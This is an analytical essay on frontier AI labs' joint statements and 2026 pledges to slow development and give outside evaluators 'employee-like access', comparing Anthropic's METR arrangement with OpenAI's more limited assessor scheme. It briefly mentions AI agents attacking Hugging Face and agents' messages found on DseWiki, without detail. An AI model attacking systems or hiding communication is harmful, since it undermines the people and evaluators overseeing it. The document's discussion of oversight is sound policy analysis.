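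Almost ninety times as many people signed this letter as the 2024 one, but they asked much less of their employers. The thirteen who signed in 2024 wanted their own companies to give up powers over staff, and most of those still employed were afraid to be named. The 1,134 who signed this one asked the government to prepare something that companies might need one day. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI welcomed the idea and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Signing a letter that the chief scientist has signed and the company supports carries little risk, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people would defy their managers.

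The labs also agree on less than the list suggests. Willison discusses the statement alongside an open letter defending open-weight models, which appeared at about the same time. Anthropic did not sign that letter and instead published its own position, stressing the danger of misuse and calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Companies can most easily write joint letters on subjects where their interests don't conflict.

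### Amodei promises and Altman follows

Altman was already talking about pacing in July. He said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that work on safety could keep up. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that more capable agents might do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

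1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

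Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman wrote on X that evaluators with such access were a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis was also supportive, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

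Mark Zuckerberg implicitly disagreed. He suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns as an example of a company acting on its own. On this view, a lab does not need a pact to be careful.

The second step was bound to be harder than the first because parts of it would need government support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

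### Had they kept their promises by December?

Anthropic had largely begun to do what it promised. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. The non-profit SecureBio, at the bottom, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

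OpenAI took two months and promised less than the other scheme. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including a principle that gave it time to fix problems before they became public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of their terms. The table compares the two schemes.

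| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, on the model of inspectors based permanently in large banks | Four months for Apollo's six staff, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | What each task needs; METR begins with the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it hasn't approved |
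| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data | Apollo must accept redactions of confidential information, though not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects the company from false rumours, but it also prevents Apollo from reporting a shortened test on an employee's word alone.

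Goodfire's arrangement least resembles an inspection. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Sydney Von Arx, who helped discover the agents' messages on DseWiki, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because they show evaluators what they have missed. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships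 over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz is glad that the scheme exists and calls the assessors good choices, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because assessors who can speak freely only to approved colleagues don't have an employee's access. Still, OpenAI has begun something useful and may extend it.

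Anthropic's record also has a gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and share its main conclusions, but readers can't check how it reached them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that this study had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would have shown other labs how to go faster. The embedded team's terms allow fewer redactions, though they still allow model architecture to be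 redacted. What METR publishes under those terms will test the promise better than this study does.

None of these accounts mentions a similar team at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The owners of all three signed the White House accord at the end of September, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't require employee-like access.

### Friends, shared interests or publicity?

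It isn't clear how the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" gathered their signatures. By the first evening the statement had about 86% of the names it would have five days later, so most people had probably signed before the public heard of it. If so, somebody circulated a draft at several rival companies without the press finding out. The draft could easily have spread through friendships between staff or through managers, and an employee who received it from her chief scientist wouldn't have needed a friend at another lab.

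Publicity mattered more for the timing. Members of the safety community had wanted a way to slow AI development for years, but they got more than a thousand colleagues to sign publicly only after the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people well outside the community.

Personal ties are the weakest explanation for the leaders' agreement. Altman and Amodei had fallen out badly by the time Amodei left OpenAI, yet they agreed within days on evaluators and on the need to slow down. Both had other reasons to agree. Altman was trying to repair OpenAI's reputation, and Anthropic had less to lose from a slowdown because it was ahead.

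The joint paper is the strongest evidence that friendships across labs can produce joint action. Writing it required agreement on a technical argument, which takes more trust than signing a petition. But the people with the closest ties were mostly researchers with no power over training or launches. The Pentagon letter may not have required friendship, because its signatories only needed to know that enough strangers at the other company agreed with them.

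### A standard that people can quote

The letters and pledges differ greatly in how easily anyone could tell that a lab had fallen short.

| Joint action | What would fall short of it | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 letter | Punishing someone for warning about risks | The person punished, and the public if they speak |
| Paper on readable reasoning | Making a model's reasoning harder to read without weighing the cost | The lab's researchers |
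| Tests of each other's models | Nothing, since neither lab promised to act on the results | Nobody |
| Pentagon letter | Taking the terms that Anthropic refused | The public, when the contract is announced |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing a lab does, since it asks the government to act | Nobody |
| September pledges | Giving evaluators less access than an employee has | The evaluators |

The September pledges come closest to a norm that others could enforce, because they are specific and outsiders would see a breach and could talk about it. But Altman didn't say what should happen if OpenAI didn't keep them. Evaluators could refuse to take part, but then the public would know even less about OpenAI.

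Defenders of joint statements can reply that people can't condemn a lab for breaking a standard that nobody has stated. The promises in the labs' safety frameworks have been vague enough that labs could easily claim to have kept them. Altman's phrase "employee-like access" gave critics a more specific standard. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, they were comparing its terms with that phrase, and NPR built its story around the difference. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers were among those who objected.

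Anthropic has also been criticized for acting against its stated aims. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was embarrassing mainly because its chief executive, Amodei, had just asked everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's aims, such as dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. Amodei answered in detail with his own list, which included the delay of a model called Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. His reply suggests that he cares about the standard Calvin was holding him to.

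But a lab can choose which standard to answer to. OpenAI linked its assessors to the White House accord, which it has plausibly honoured, and according to Mowshowitz it did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. Competing standards let a company appear to keep its promises when it has kept only the easier ones.

Amodei now seems to want something firmer than promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation before turning to what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Altman's pledge will be easier to judge in about March 2027, when Apollo's four months inside OpenAI should end and the company will have to decide whether to let the assessors see more.
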